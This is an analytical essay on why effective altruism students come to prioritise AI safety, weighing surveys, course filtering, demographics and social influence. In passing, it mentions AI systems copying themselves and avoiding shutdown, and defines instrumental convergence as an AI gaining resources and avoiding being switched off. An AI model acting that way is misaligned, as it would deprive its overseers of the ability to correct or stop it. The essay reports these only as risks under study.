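People may reject deference to mainstream experts because they think independently or because they believe those experts underestimate AI. They may still defer to others within EA. But students don't have to reject mainstream opinion to accept the first premise. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 16%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

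In a survey of about 600 EA members in the winter of 2023–24, most respondents said that EA's philosophical ideas had done more to get them involved than the specific causes it works on. About 57% thought they would probably have joined even if EA had done little on the causes they cared about most at the time, while 32% thought they probably would not have. These answers are consistent with people joining for EA's way of reasoning and then following it to AI. But the questions were about joining EA, not choosing AI safety, and people may prefer to remember being persuaded by principles.

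### Does hearing the argument change minds?

The most direct evidence comes from the survey that 89 people completed before and after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of existential risk from AI, assuming companies can develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 did not change them.

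Newcomers raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. The average increase was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, so that share had little room to rise, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

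These results suggest that an argument can change the views of someone who hasn't heard it before. They are much weaker evidence about undergraduates, because only four took part. All the participants had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on average they already thought catastrophe was as likely as not. Some may have reported higher estimates because they felt this was expected of them, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. No comparison group heard a weaker argument from an equally good speaker, so the delivery may have mattered more than the argument.

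The survey ended that evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted. It may not have, because before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard little. If the arguments had a large and lasting effect, the well-informed group should have given higher estimates, unless the less informed people who chose to attend were already unusually worried.

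*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts in which those who knew least about AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made the others more concerned, but experts who were already concerned also had more reason to read about AI safety.

Longer debates between well-informed people have produced very little agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and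 forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

The 2023 project behind Hassan's 7.6% was a second attempt, designed to find out why the two sides disagreed. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

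Many of those who did change their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher. Another raised an estimate partly because of a discussion about "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. That person later lowered the estimate again, expecting regulation to slow AI down.

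A first-year student is probably more like the newcomers at Harvard than like these forecasters, whom the institute recruited because they strongly disagreed. People with settled views have usually heard the main arguments and found answers to them. A student with no view yet may be much easier to persuade, whether or not the argument is sound. A good test would randomly assign first-year students to read the case for AI safety, a strong criticism of it or something unrelated, and then ask their views again months later.

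### Has progress in AI made the argument stronger?

Some people became more receptive as they watched AI improve. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI alignment group, lost his early doubts this way. By May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology, Mukobi was hearing students discuss AI safety in the corridors of the computer science building. Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat, but ChatGPT and later models convinced him that universities should make room to think about AI safety.

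AI has advanced much further since then. By early 2026, AI systems had shown they could win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. They were also increasingly acting on their own as agents. Students no longer have to imagine a highly capable machine, because they can use one for their coursework.

But this progress mostly supports a part of the argument that informed sceptics already accept. In 2023, the median sceptic in the forecasting project gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. The two groups disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals and escape human control. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether AI could solve new mathematical problems.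 According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics would instead take notice of real demonstrations of danger, such as AI systems that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

A student who starts to worry because chatbots have improved is therefore responding to relevant evidence, but still needs a separate reason to think capable AI will be hard to control. Progress can also weaken the third premise, because as AI becomes more impressive, more researchers and governments pay attention to its dangers, and each additional person makes less difference.

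The EA Survey offers some evidence that members' views of AI have changed more than their ethics. Between 2022 and 2024, the average priority rating for AI rose while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so growing belief in longtermism can't explain the rise. Respondents may have come to see an AI catastrophe as more likely or closer, although the two rounds reached different people. Progress since ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because AI's rating was already climbing steadily from 2019 to 2022.

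## Does AI safety appeal to a particular kind of student?

Students who hear the same argument and watch the same progress in AI may differ in whether they change their career plans, probably partly because the students themselves differ. AI safety suits people who enjoy technical puzzles and want to use a degree in computing or mathematics. This helps to explain who goes into the research, but not why students with no background in AI also come to see it as the most pressing problem. Gender and ethnicity have only weak or inconsistent links with members' priorities.

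Joining EA and turning to AI are also separate decisions, and a trait may affect only one of them. Rethink Charity found that many members change their main cause after they join.

### Puzzles, papers and a small field

Evan Osgood, the Penn student who became convinced at a summer programme, is a good example of a student who suits the field. He studies engineering and business, and works with a Penn professor on prompt injection, an attack that slips hostile instructions into the text a language model reads. According to 34th Street Magazine, he plans to publish a paper soon, although he won't graduate until 2028. In many older sciences, students need years of coursework before they can work on an unanswered question.

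AI safety was a small enough field in 2022 that newcomers could reach its open problems quickly. An EA organiser who wanted more members to try it published a suggested route, which began with at least six hours on an unsolved puzzle about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The organiser advised people who hated those hours to consider other work and those who found them fun to continue. They would then learn the basics, which would take between 20 and 150 hours, before summarising existing papers, studying the plans of leading researchers and starting original work.

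The same organiser advised people not to try if they had worked reasonably hard for the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and still scored below 700, roughly the 90th percentile. Nobody knows how many students followed this advice, but those who did were sorting themselves by enjoyment and mathematical ability before they had done any research.

Technical students seem to respond more to AI safety than to EA in general. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a 2023 essay on community building ("CB"), an organiser who helped set up MIT's AI alignment group reports that MIT's AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, with similar publicity. About two dozen participants in the AI safety programmes had done very well in international mathematics, science or research competitions, or had significant research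 experience. Very few students like that joined the EA programmes. The organiser saw a similar but smaller difference at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

These figures come from one organiser in an unusual year, when ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI and the collapse of FTX had damaged EA's reputation. MIT also has far more technical students than most universities. Still, a fivefold difference is large, and someone at Carnegie Mellon replied that AI safety and EA events there attracted mostly different people.

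Programmes also choose their students. The Atlas Fellowship, the summer programme that Osgood attended, selected 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants in 2022. When students chosen this way become interested in AI safety, the selectors' preferences may explain their interest as much as the subject's appeal does.

### Did computing students talk themselves into it?

A less flattering version of the argument from fit is that people who are good at computing decide that computing will save the world. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this charge in Vox in August 2015, after an EA Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View. He thought the computer science majors had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reproduces the opening of his article,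 in which an organiser tells the audience that they are all trying to change the world. Matthews left worried, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes him as saying that EA's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members".

Matthews knew the movement well. *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* quotes a passage from his 2022 history of EA in which he recalls first encountering the movement in 2013 and admits that he finds it hard to write about dispassionately.

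His charge could be true even if everyone is honest. A student who enjoys programming would like it to be the most valuable thing to do, so they check arguments for programming less carefully than arguments for, say, retraining as a nurse. If thousands of members with similar skills do this, they can reach a shared conclusion that none of them has properly tested.

Some EA members replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that working out which problems to focus on is half of the movement's project. This explains why EA discusses AI at all, but it doesn't address Matthews's doubt that people with such similar backgrounds would compare those problems fairly.

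The best evidence for his view comes from Columbia. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of the EA group there says that almost every highly engaged member the president knew had settled on AI safety. The exceptions were students who already had a strong background in biology, who went into biosecurity, and those who had cared deeply about animals before they joined, who went into animal welfare. If members chose causes by impartial comparison alone, their earlier interests shouldn't have mattered so much.

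But earlier training can be a good reason to choose a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average person does 10 units of good a year in AI safety and 7 in biosecurity, and that a biology degree doubles what someone can do in biosecurity. A biologist would do 14 units of good in biosecurity and 10 in AI safety, so biosecurity is the right choice for them even though AI safety is better for most people. The same reasoning can justify a computing student's choice of AI safety, so the pattern at Columbia fits both sensible planning and wishful thinking.

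The rest of the Columbia account counts against Matthews. In the last week of an introductory course that the president was leading, five participants named the problem they considered most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had studied AI. Five students are too few to show how common this is, but if AI safety were only a way for computing students to flatter themselves, it should not have appealed to students without a background in AI.

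Computing skills are also useful in many causes that don't depend on a theory about AI catastrophe. Osgood, for example, uses his degree as chief data officer at a non-profit that helps Ukrainian refugees leave the country safely.

The MIT organiser's impression, held with low confidence, was that the students most involved in AI safety groups ask how they can reduce existential risk as much as possible, not which part of the problem is most stimulating. But students have a reason to sound serious about risk in front of someone who runs a group devoted to it. Commenters on the essay had met people interested in AI safety who were applying for jobs that make AI more capable, either alongside safety jobs or after failing to get one. These applications are easier to explain if the applicants wanted interesting work on AI than if they only wanted to reduce the risk, though they may also just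 have needed a job.

The organiser who published the 2022 route had noticed the opposite problem in many EA members with strong quantitative skills, who agreed that AI was the greatest risk but had no plans to do technical research. The organiser thought they were comparing themselves with a few hundred very visible researchers and concluding that their talents lay elsewhere. If these members had adopted the belief to glorify their skills, they should have been eager to use those skills.

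By May 2023 the same organiser had come to think that most early-career members should try AI governance, through research, policy work or advocacy. Governance work requires writing, negotiating and understanding institutions, and a mathematics degree gives no special advantage in any of these. AI safety courses now often include a policy track, so the field is also a reasonable fit for students of law, politics or economics.

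Fit therefore seems to affect what students do about AI more than whether they worry about it. Data from the EA Survey could be used to test this, but the survey's 2022 and 2024 models of members' priorities don't include degree subject. Even if Matthews was right about people's motives, that would be a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

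### The traits behind an interest in effective altruism

Students might also differ in their moral outlook before they hear about AI. A team of researchers ran ten studies to find out who likes EA on first contact, and identified two traits. "Expansive altruism" is a willingness to spend one's own time or money on helping others, including distant strangers who arouse no strong emotion. "Effectiveness-focus" is a preference for whatever does the most good with limited resources, even when that means turning away someone who needs help. The researchers measured each trait by asking people to rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

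A teaching assistant later gave the same statements to first-year students in Stanford's class on preventing human extinction. The table includes their results.

| Group | People | Average expansive altruism | Average effectiveness-focus | Averaged 5 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults recruited online | 534 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% |
| New York University undergraduates | 96 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6% |
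| Stanford students in the extinction class | 27 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4% |
| EA members | 226 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% |

Among the US adults, the two traits correlated at only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Generous people are often uninterested in efficiency, and vice versa, so few people are strong in both.

The New York students are the most relevant group because 69% of them had never heard of EA and almost none of the others could explain it. After they read a short summary of EA, their agreement with it correlated with expansive altruism (0.46) and effectiveness-focus (0.35). The 0.46 correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in agreement. Openness to changing career correlated with expansive altruism (0.33), but its correlation with effectiveness-focus was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

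These numbers probably overstate how well the scales predict interest in EA. While developing the scales, the researchers dropped statements that didn't predict that interest, so the remaining ones were bound to predict it fairly well. And EA members may score highly partly because they learned to think this way in the movement. The New York sample avoids the second problem, but the researchers recruited it through the business school, whose students may be less altruistic than others.

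The study contains very little about AI in particular. In the most relevant question, EA members chose the cause they considered most important, and 48% chose "existential risk mitigation / longtermism". They scored higher on both traits than those who chose global poverty, with 5.9 to 5.3 on expansive altruism and 6.2 to 5.8 on effectiveness-focus.

The first of these gaps is partly circular, because one of the six statements about altruism is that people should put a lot of emphasis on those who will live thousands of years from now, and longtermists agree with that almost by definition. The effectiveness gap doesn't have this problem, but it is small. The longtermists also identified more strongly with EA, so both gaps could reflect the link between engagement and longtermism that the EA Survey finds.

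The Stanford results are more suggestive. These students had chosen a class on human extinction, yet they scored about the same as the New York students, and only one of the 27 averaged 5 or more on both traits. The teaching assistant called the exercise "fast-and-dirty", and 27 people is a tiny sample. But the results hint that students can find extinction risk interesting without sharing EA's unusual moral outlook.

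Enjoyment of hard thinking may also help bring people into EA. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a study of people who have promised to give at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an EA organisation. According to the study's abstract, reproduced on *Other data*, a page of research on giving, the study surveyed 536 people. The pledgers scored higher than others from the same countries on "need for cognition", which means enjoying mental effort, and on willingness to consider views that conflict with their own. They were also better at recognising fear in other people's faces. A movement full of people who like difficult ideas will probably listen to a strange argument about AI for longer than most groups would. But the study didn't test whether the pledgers worried about AI.

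A technical education seems to make only a slight difference to whether people like EA. Among 134 American adults with a degree, neither trait was related to the subject they had studied. Science and engineering graduates were somewhat more interested in reading a book about EA (a correlation of 0.21). The difference at MIT was much larger, but it appeared when the invitation mentioned AI.

### Gender, ethnicity and class

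A harsher explanation is that AI safety appeals to people who have little else to worry about. A former Atlas fellow, whom 34th Street Magazine calls Alice, noticed during her first lesson on AI alignment how white and male the movement was. She concluded that AI frightens very rich white men because it is the only thing they have to fear. Timnit Gebru makes a related objection, that people whom AI already harms have more urgent problems than a future catastrophe.

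EA's membership fits Alice's description. In the 2024 survey, 69% of respondents were men and 75% were white. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, partly because EA groups recruit heavily there. But if her explanation is right, white men in EA should also favour AI clearly more than other members. The surveys mostly report these preferences for longtermist causes as a group, which include AI.

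| Survey | Men compared with other respondents | White respondents compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Among more engaged members, no difference in support for longtermist causes. Men gave lower ratings to causes such as global poverty. | Not in the model |
| 2022 | Men leaned more towards longtermist causes. | White respondents leaned slightly more towards longtermist causes. |
| 2024 | Men gave marginally more resources to longtermist causes. | No substantial difference |

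Moss found that in 2020, women and non-binary members gave higher ratings than men did to causes that help people alive today, at every level of engagement. The highly engaged among them supported longtermist causes about as much as men did. The pattern was similar in 2024. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss highlight that women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did, but they highlight no such difference for AI.

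Attitudes to risk may explain some of the remaining difference. In the 2022 data, Elsey and Moss found that men were more likely to be risk-neutral and to accept actions with a small chance of a large effect. Those two attitudes, longtermism and a belief in the importance of digital minds together accounted for about 30% of the variation in people's preference for longtermist causes over others. Being white had only a few small associations with these views.

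Alice's explanation has other problems. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill rich white men too, so their fear for themselves doesn't explain why EA members give AI a higher priority than nuclear security. About 46% of respondents in 2024 were vegetarian or vegan, and global health tied with AI as the top cause, which would be surprising if members cared only about threats to people like themselves. And while AI has risen as a priority, the share of respondents who are men has fallen from 76% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share who are white from 83% in 2018 to 75%.

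These objections don't rule out a different version of her idea, because the surveys only reach people who joined EA and stayed. If a focus on AI puts women off joining, the women surveyed will be the ones who don't mind it, and their answers will look like men's.

Some of the gender gap seems to arise when people first encounter EA. In the researchers' study, 75 American adults averaged 5 or more on both traits, and 73% of them were men, compared with 54% of the whole sample. The 73% figure is close to the proportion of men in EA. The study's summary of EA covered the movement's key ideas, and the two scales don't mention AI, so men may be overrepresented for reasons that apply before AI comes up. With only 75 people, though, the match could be a coincidence.

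Women also leave for reasons unrelated to causes. On the last night of the Atlas programme, an instructor took Alice aside and argued that biological differences might explain why men do better in logical activities and in EA. He had set a timer and told her she could go when it rang. By then she was crying. She told the magazine that three men had challenged her beliefs like this over about two weeks, and she cut back her contact with EA afterwards. The magazine also cites a 2023 TIME article with seven accounts of sexual harassment, coercion or assault within the movement. Brian Berkey, the Penn philosopher, said EA had often failed to condemn such behaviour, but he didn't think the problem was unique to EA.

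Nobody knows how many women have left because of experiences like these. Women make up a larger share of people who joined EA recently than of those who joined long ago, which could mean that the movement now recruits more women or that women leave sooner. Moss found in 2020 that women and non-binary members were more likely than men to name EA groups and personal contacts as a good influence on their involvement, but members who had quit because of a bad experience were unlikely to answer.

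Even if many women left effective altruism, average support for AI safety would rise only slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that men give AI safety an average rating of 3.9 and women 3.7. The overall average would be 3.80 in a group that is half women and 3.84 in one that is 30% women. Women's departures matter greatly for other reasons, but they can't explain why AI safety became a leading cause.

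Alice now runs advocacy projects for minority students. She argues that people solve problems best when they understand them closely and work with those affected, so it is sometimes right to "stay at home". Her principle is similar to the argument from fit. A computing student who knows the technology well could use it to defend working on AI, but might know very little about the people AI harms.

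The evidence covers class less than any other part of her explanation or Matthews's. The 2022 and 2024 models of members' priorities include gender and ethnicity but not income or family background. The former Columbia president writes that most EA organisers come from wealthy families, but this is one person's impression of a few selective American universities. Wealth could matter in a simpler way than Alice suggests. A student with no debts and parents who can help with rent can afford to spend a summer on unpaid research or risk a career in a young field, while an equally worried classmate without that support may need to take a safer job. Researchers could test this by asking new members about family income and comparing those who worry about AI with those who go on to work on it.

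## Do introductory courses change students' minds or filter who stays?

An EA group can care much more about AI at the end of an introductory course than in week one without anyone having changed their mind, because the students who found the AI sessions far-fetched may have stopped coming. The limited before-and-after data suggests that courses do change some minds. But organisers rarely record what the students who left thought, so nobody knows how much of the shift is due to persuasion rather than filtering.

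### Eight weeks at Columbia

Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group, saw almost all his most engaged members settle on AI safety. He blames both persuasion and filtering. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, published in August 2023 after he resigned, parodies the group's eight-week introductory course, the Arete Fellowship. In the parody, students spend the first two weeks learning that their time and money can do immense good and that some charities are far better than others. In the last week, the organisers urge them to go to conferences, retreats and the San Francisco Bay Area.

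The weeks in between match a real syllabus from Williams College, *Introductory Fellowship*, closely in order but not in tone.

| Week | Banerjee's parody | Williams syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Empathy is nice, so empathise with animals. | Should we care about animal suffering as well as human suffering? |
| 4 | The world might end, and this matters more than anything so far. | Existential risks, such as a pandemic worse than COVID-19 |
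| 5 | Care about future beings. If that sounds weird, take ideas more seriously. | Longtermism, and tools for forecasting the future |
| 6 | AI will kill everyone, and you should be working on it. | Could AI transform the world this century, and should we worry? |
| 7 | Tell us what you think, but expect a lecture if you criticise EA. | What do you think? |

Banerjee says he is "obviously exaggerating" but thinks the parody is close to how these courses feel, especially when a new and excited organiser runs them. Reading a syllabus wouldn't show whether he is right, because an organiser can use the same reading to start an open discussion or a sales pitch. One commenter pointed out that the standard advice to facilitators is to guide the conversation, not to win people over.

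Organisers also disagreed about the syllabus. One thought three weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI was too much for beginners. This organiser's own first course had spent only one of its six weeks on longtermism, which left time to come round to the idea slowly. Three weeks of it might have frightened the organiser away. Another replied that leaving these topics out would be less honest, since students would soon find EA job boards full of them. That organiser's group had still found the AI week "a bit much" and made its career readings optional.

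A member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's online courses team said the standard curriculum already included readings on causes that EA might have overlooked. The team was considering adding survey data on members' priorities and material on groupthink, but the staff member guessed that much of the problem came from how people treat one another rather than from the readings. A facilitator of the online version gave a similar account. Its participants had gone into climate change, biosecurity and founding charities as well as AI safety, and the facilitator attributed this variety to the lack of a local group to impress.

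Columbia still runs the course. Its application form for autumn 2025 advertises eight weekly discussions about careers, cost-effectiveness and cause prioritisation, with an optional free dinner after each (Columbia EA, 2025). The description doesn't mention AI, but an advertisement is a poor guide to how much time a course spends on it. Each section has three to five students and one or two facilitators, so an enthusiastic facilitator could have a lot of influence.

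### How a group can shift when nobody changes their mind

Banerjee thinks the later weeks win some students over because the facilitator is passionate, the subject is frightening, or they feel expected to agree. He also thinks students who liked the sessions on charities and animals but rejected longtermism or AI often leave because they mistakenly decide that EA has no place for them.

A group's overall views can shift just because some members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 students sign up and 20 of them already favour AI safety. In each round of activities, such as the introductory course and then an advanced one, 40% of those who favour AI safety stay, but only 10% of the others do.

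| | Favour AI | Favour another cause | Total | Share favouring AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| After one round | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 80% |

The fractions are averages over many such groups. Each round multiplies the ratio of AI supporters to everyone else by 40 ÷ 10 = 4, so it goes from 1:4 to 1:1 and then to 4:1. The result depends on the ratio of the two rates. If 40% of AI supporters and 30% of the others stayed each time, AI supporters' share would rise from 20% to 31% after two rounds. With equal rates, it would stay at 20% even if nearly everyone left.

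Filtering can raise the share of AI supporters but not their number, which falls here from 20 to about 3. If a course ends with more AI supporters than it began with, and nobody new has joined, it must have changed someone's mind. Banerjee's remark about his most engaged members describes only the share of AI supporters, so it fits either explanation.

The filter may also reinforce itself, because groups often recruit facilitators from the students who stayed. Yale's group once recruited several facilitators whose only experience of EA was the previous term's course. If the students who stay mostly favour AI safety, the next class will hear about it from facilitators who favour it.

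Banerjee suspects that he overestimates the influence of facilitators, and that people become highly engaged mainly because their worldview was already close to EA's, which would favour filtering. His own experience doesn't fit this well, since he loved the course but came to prioritise AI safety only at a retreat after it had ended.

### Two students out of five

The only figures in Banerjee's account come from the five students he taught. In the final week, two of them named AI safety as the most pressing problem. He took this as a sign that something had gone wrong, because neither had a background in AI.

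One commenter replied that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and would rather have known whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words or were just repeating phrases they had heard. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can prioritize climate change.

The two could also have favoured AI before the course began, since Banerjee reports only the answers from the last week. If one in five applicants already favoured AI, a random group of five would include at least two of them about 26% of the time, even if the course persuaded no one.

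Banerjee then put his time into getting the two students who chose AI to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and he didn't follow up with the other three. He now regards this as a mistake. If other organisers do the same, students who prefer global health may leave because nobody invited them to the next event, even if they had no objection to the AI sessions.

### Who leaves, and why

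Much of the filtering happens before the first session. For its summer 2020 course, Yale's group received more than 80 applications, interviewed 40 people and admitted about 15. It later planned to accept almost everyone who could commit the time, but still reject applicants whose statements directly conflicted with EA.

*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* describes a check on whether interview scores predicted students' later involvement. The organisers had scored applicants on six qualities. They then ranked the students who took the course by how involved they later became, from group president down to those who dropped out and never came back. Across four courses in 2019 and 2020, the correlation between the interview and involvement rankings ranged from −0.23 to 0.10.

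If worldview decides who stays, as Banerjee suspects, interviewers who were trying to predict involvement should have done better than this. But the groups were tiny. For autumn 2019, the margin of error ran from −0.37 to 0.69, so the relationship could still be strong. Yale had also rejected many of the low scorers. A commenter compared this to professional basketball, where height is a poor predictor of which players earn most because all of them are tall.

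The EA group at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise. Total application scores didn't predict involvement there either, but some components did. Applicants who seemed more altruistic, or who already understood EA, became more involved in the group during the course. Admitted students were also more likely than rejected applicants to take part in the group's other activities, but this difference disappeared after accounting for application scores. The course may therefore have mostly admitted people who would have taken part anyway. This analysis was also small and covered a single term, and neither group's analysis included applicants' views on AI.

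Many students probably leave for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *Why student groups should run summer fellowships*, four participants in one of Yale's summer courses facilitated in the autumn, while nobody from the spring 2021 course ever did. At Northeastern University's London campus, attendance used to fall during the introductory course. *Running a project based intro fellowship* reports that fewer students dropped out after the organisers added a practical project and spent more time getting to know participants. Students who leave because of exams, or because they haven't made friends, make a group smaller without changing its balance of opinion, unless AI enthusiasts are less likely to leave for these reasons.

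Some students leave or avoid EA groups because of AI safety. A commenter on Banerjee's essay had helped restart an EA club at another university, then left because other members wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. A member of the University of Illinois group knew at least five people who kept away from EA because of its focus on AI alignment. All had a solid background in AI or in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as intended. If this is common, groups are losing some of the students best able to test the argument for AI safety.

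Another organiser, in *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?*, describes people who care about education policy or conservation drifting away once they see how little room EA has for their interests. This is filtering by cause, but it isn't quite what Banerjee describes, because EA has never ranked those causes highly, whereas global health and animal welfare are two of its main ones.

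AI reading groups can filter students by design. One run by Columbia University Effective Altruism opens with why human-level AI would matter and when it might arrive. After the second week, students who can't commit to the remaining six weeks, or who feel the course isn't for them, can make a "graceful exit". The organisers reasonably want good discussions among those who stay, but a survey in week eight would miss most of the people who found the opening weeks unconvincing.

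Filtering is probably much weaker among established members. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* finds that about 95% of highly engaged people were still involved a year later. The researcher Peter Wildeford estimated that about 60% of people in the movement as a whole stay for at least four or five years, or roughly 89% each year.

At rates like these, departures change a group slowly. Suppose 95% of AI supporters and 85% of everyone else stay each year. The share of AI supporters would rise from 20% to only 30% in five years, whereas it reached 50% after a single round in the earlier example. If filtering explains much of the pattern in university groups, it must happen mostly during the course and in the months just after.

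### Signs that some students do change their minds

The most useful before-and-after figures come from Leaf, an organisation that runs courses for talented teenagers. It asked participants in its 2025 summer course how highly they would prioritise 13 causes, and repeated the question at the end. The results below cover the 119 who completed the final survey.

| Cause | Average before | Average after | Change |
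|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 4.14 | 3.92 | −0.22 |
| Poverty and health in poorer countries | 3.95 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Risks from AI | 3.29 | 3.61 | +0.32 |
| Nuclear security | 3.03 | 3.20 | +0.17 |
| Pandemics and other biological risks | 2.97 | 3.53 | +0.56 |

The comparison covers the same people before and after, so departures can't explain the changes. AI started well behind global poverty and finished only 0.16 points below it. But pandemics gained more than AI, so the teenagers seem to have moved towards catastrophic risks in general.

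The figures have serious limits because Leaf had no comparison group, individual answers varied widely, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The teenagers who dropped out could also have reacted differently from those who stayed. Exposure doesn't always improve students' views of EA. When the organiser of the Illinois group took seven members to an EA conference in Boston, the members' opinion of EA seemed to fall slightly after they heard more about AI safety.

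A change of view may also fade or lead to nothing. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* says that participants in Leaf's 2022 residential programme seemed to change which causes they prioritised, but that their longer-term engagement was disappointing. The 2023 residential programme did poorly in a more rigorous follow-up study, and Leaf made such programmes a lower priority. Leaf also compared participants' cause priorities before and after three programmes, but its organiser said in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* that the results would probably stay unpublished unless readers asked for them.

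The EA Survey is stronger evidence against pure filtering. In the invented example, every AI supporter who remains held that view from the start. But in the 2019 survey by Rethink Charity, 55% of people who chose the long-term future as their main cause had changed cause since joining. Some may have moved from one long-term risk to another, but people who changed cause had most often started with global poverty.

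Among those who began with global poverty or animal welfare and later switched, AI was the most common new top priority, but most had chosen something else. They had been in EA for an average of 3.6 years, and the survey didn't record when they changed their minds. An eight-week course may have persuaded them, but so may a job, a friend or several years of reading. The survey also missed anyone who heard the same arguments, disagreed and left.

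### How to measure both

Researchers could separate persuasion from filtering by surveying every student in the first session, again in the last and once more a year later. The rise in a course's average rating of AI then splits into two parts:

*finishers' average at the end − everyone's average at the start = (finishers' average at the end − finishers' average at the start) + (finishers' average at the start − everyone's average at the start)*

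The first bracket measures how much the finishers changed their minds, and the second measures filtering. Suppose a class starts with an average of 3.0, and the students who finish average 3.3 at the start and 3.8 at the end. The class average has risen by 0.8 points, of which 0.5 comes from changed minds and 0.3 from departures. Leaf's figures cover only the first bracket, because they leave out everyone who didn't complete the final survey.

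The first-session survey includes students who later leave, but the follow-up surveys need to include them too. A student who left in week three might have become more worried about AI but been too busy to continue, or might have found the whole subject silly. If leavers and finishers who started with the same views still agree a year later, the part of the course the leavers missed probably made little difference to what students believe.

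In repeated surveys, the effects of anything else that happened that term, such as the release of a striking new AI model, would still look like effects of the course. An oversubscribed course could address this by drawing lots for places. The students who missed out would answer the same questions and take the course the following term. Yale's group came close to this when it promised surplus applicants a place on a later course, but it planned to give priority to final-year students and then to first-years.

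A single course has too few students to measure any of this reliably. If individual changes typically vary by about one point, the average change among 30 students has a margin of error of about 0.36 points. That is larger than the shift towards AI in Leaf's data. With the roughly 700 people who finished an introductory course in the Centre for Effective Altruism's main support programme in 2025, the margin would be about 0.07 points.

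## How far do social pressure and deference explain the belief?

Some students may come to prioritise AI safety because their friends do, because agreeing earns respect, or because they trust people who seem to know more. Current and former EA members describe all three, so social influence almost certainly explains some students' beliefs. Nobody knows how many, because the evidence is mostly personal testimony. Measuring students' opinions before and after a course could show whether they changed their minds, but not why. Social influence explains how a belief spreads through a group better than it explains why the group settled on AI.

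### Belonging, status and deference

Students may hide their doubts for fear of losing friends. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, an essay by Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia's EA group, described a conversation with a fairly new member of a university group. The student said they "should" believe that AI safety or longtermism came first but, when asked for their actual priority, said mental health. They seemed guilty about this and had the impression that everyone else was giving the expected answer. If several members hide their doubts this way, each will see a consensus that doesn't exist.

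Students can gain status by saying that AI safety matters most. Older members may pay them more attention, even if nobody would shun a student who disagreed. Students who first say it to impress people can come to believe it sincerely, because it is uncomfortable to keep saying something one doubts.

Deference means adopting a conclusion because trusted people hold it, without assessing the reasons for it. Unlike the other two, it is an attempt to get the right answer. Most people defer to their doctor, for example, and are usually wise to do so.

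| Mechanism | What the student gets from agreeing | What would weaken the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging | Friends and a place in the group | Making friends elsewhere, or finding out that other members have doubts too |
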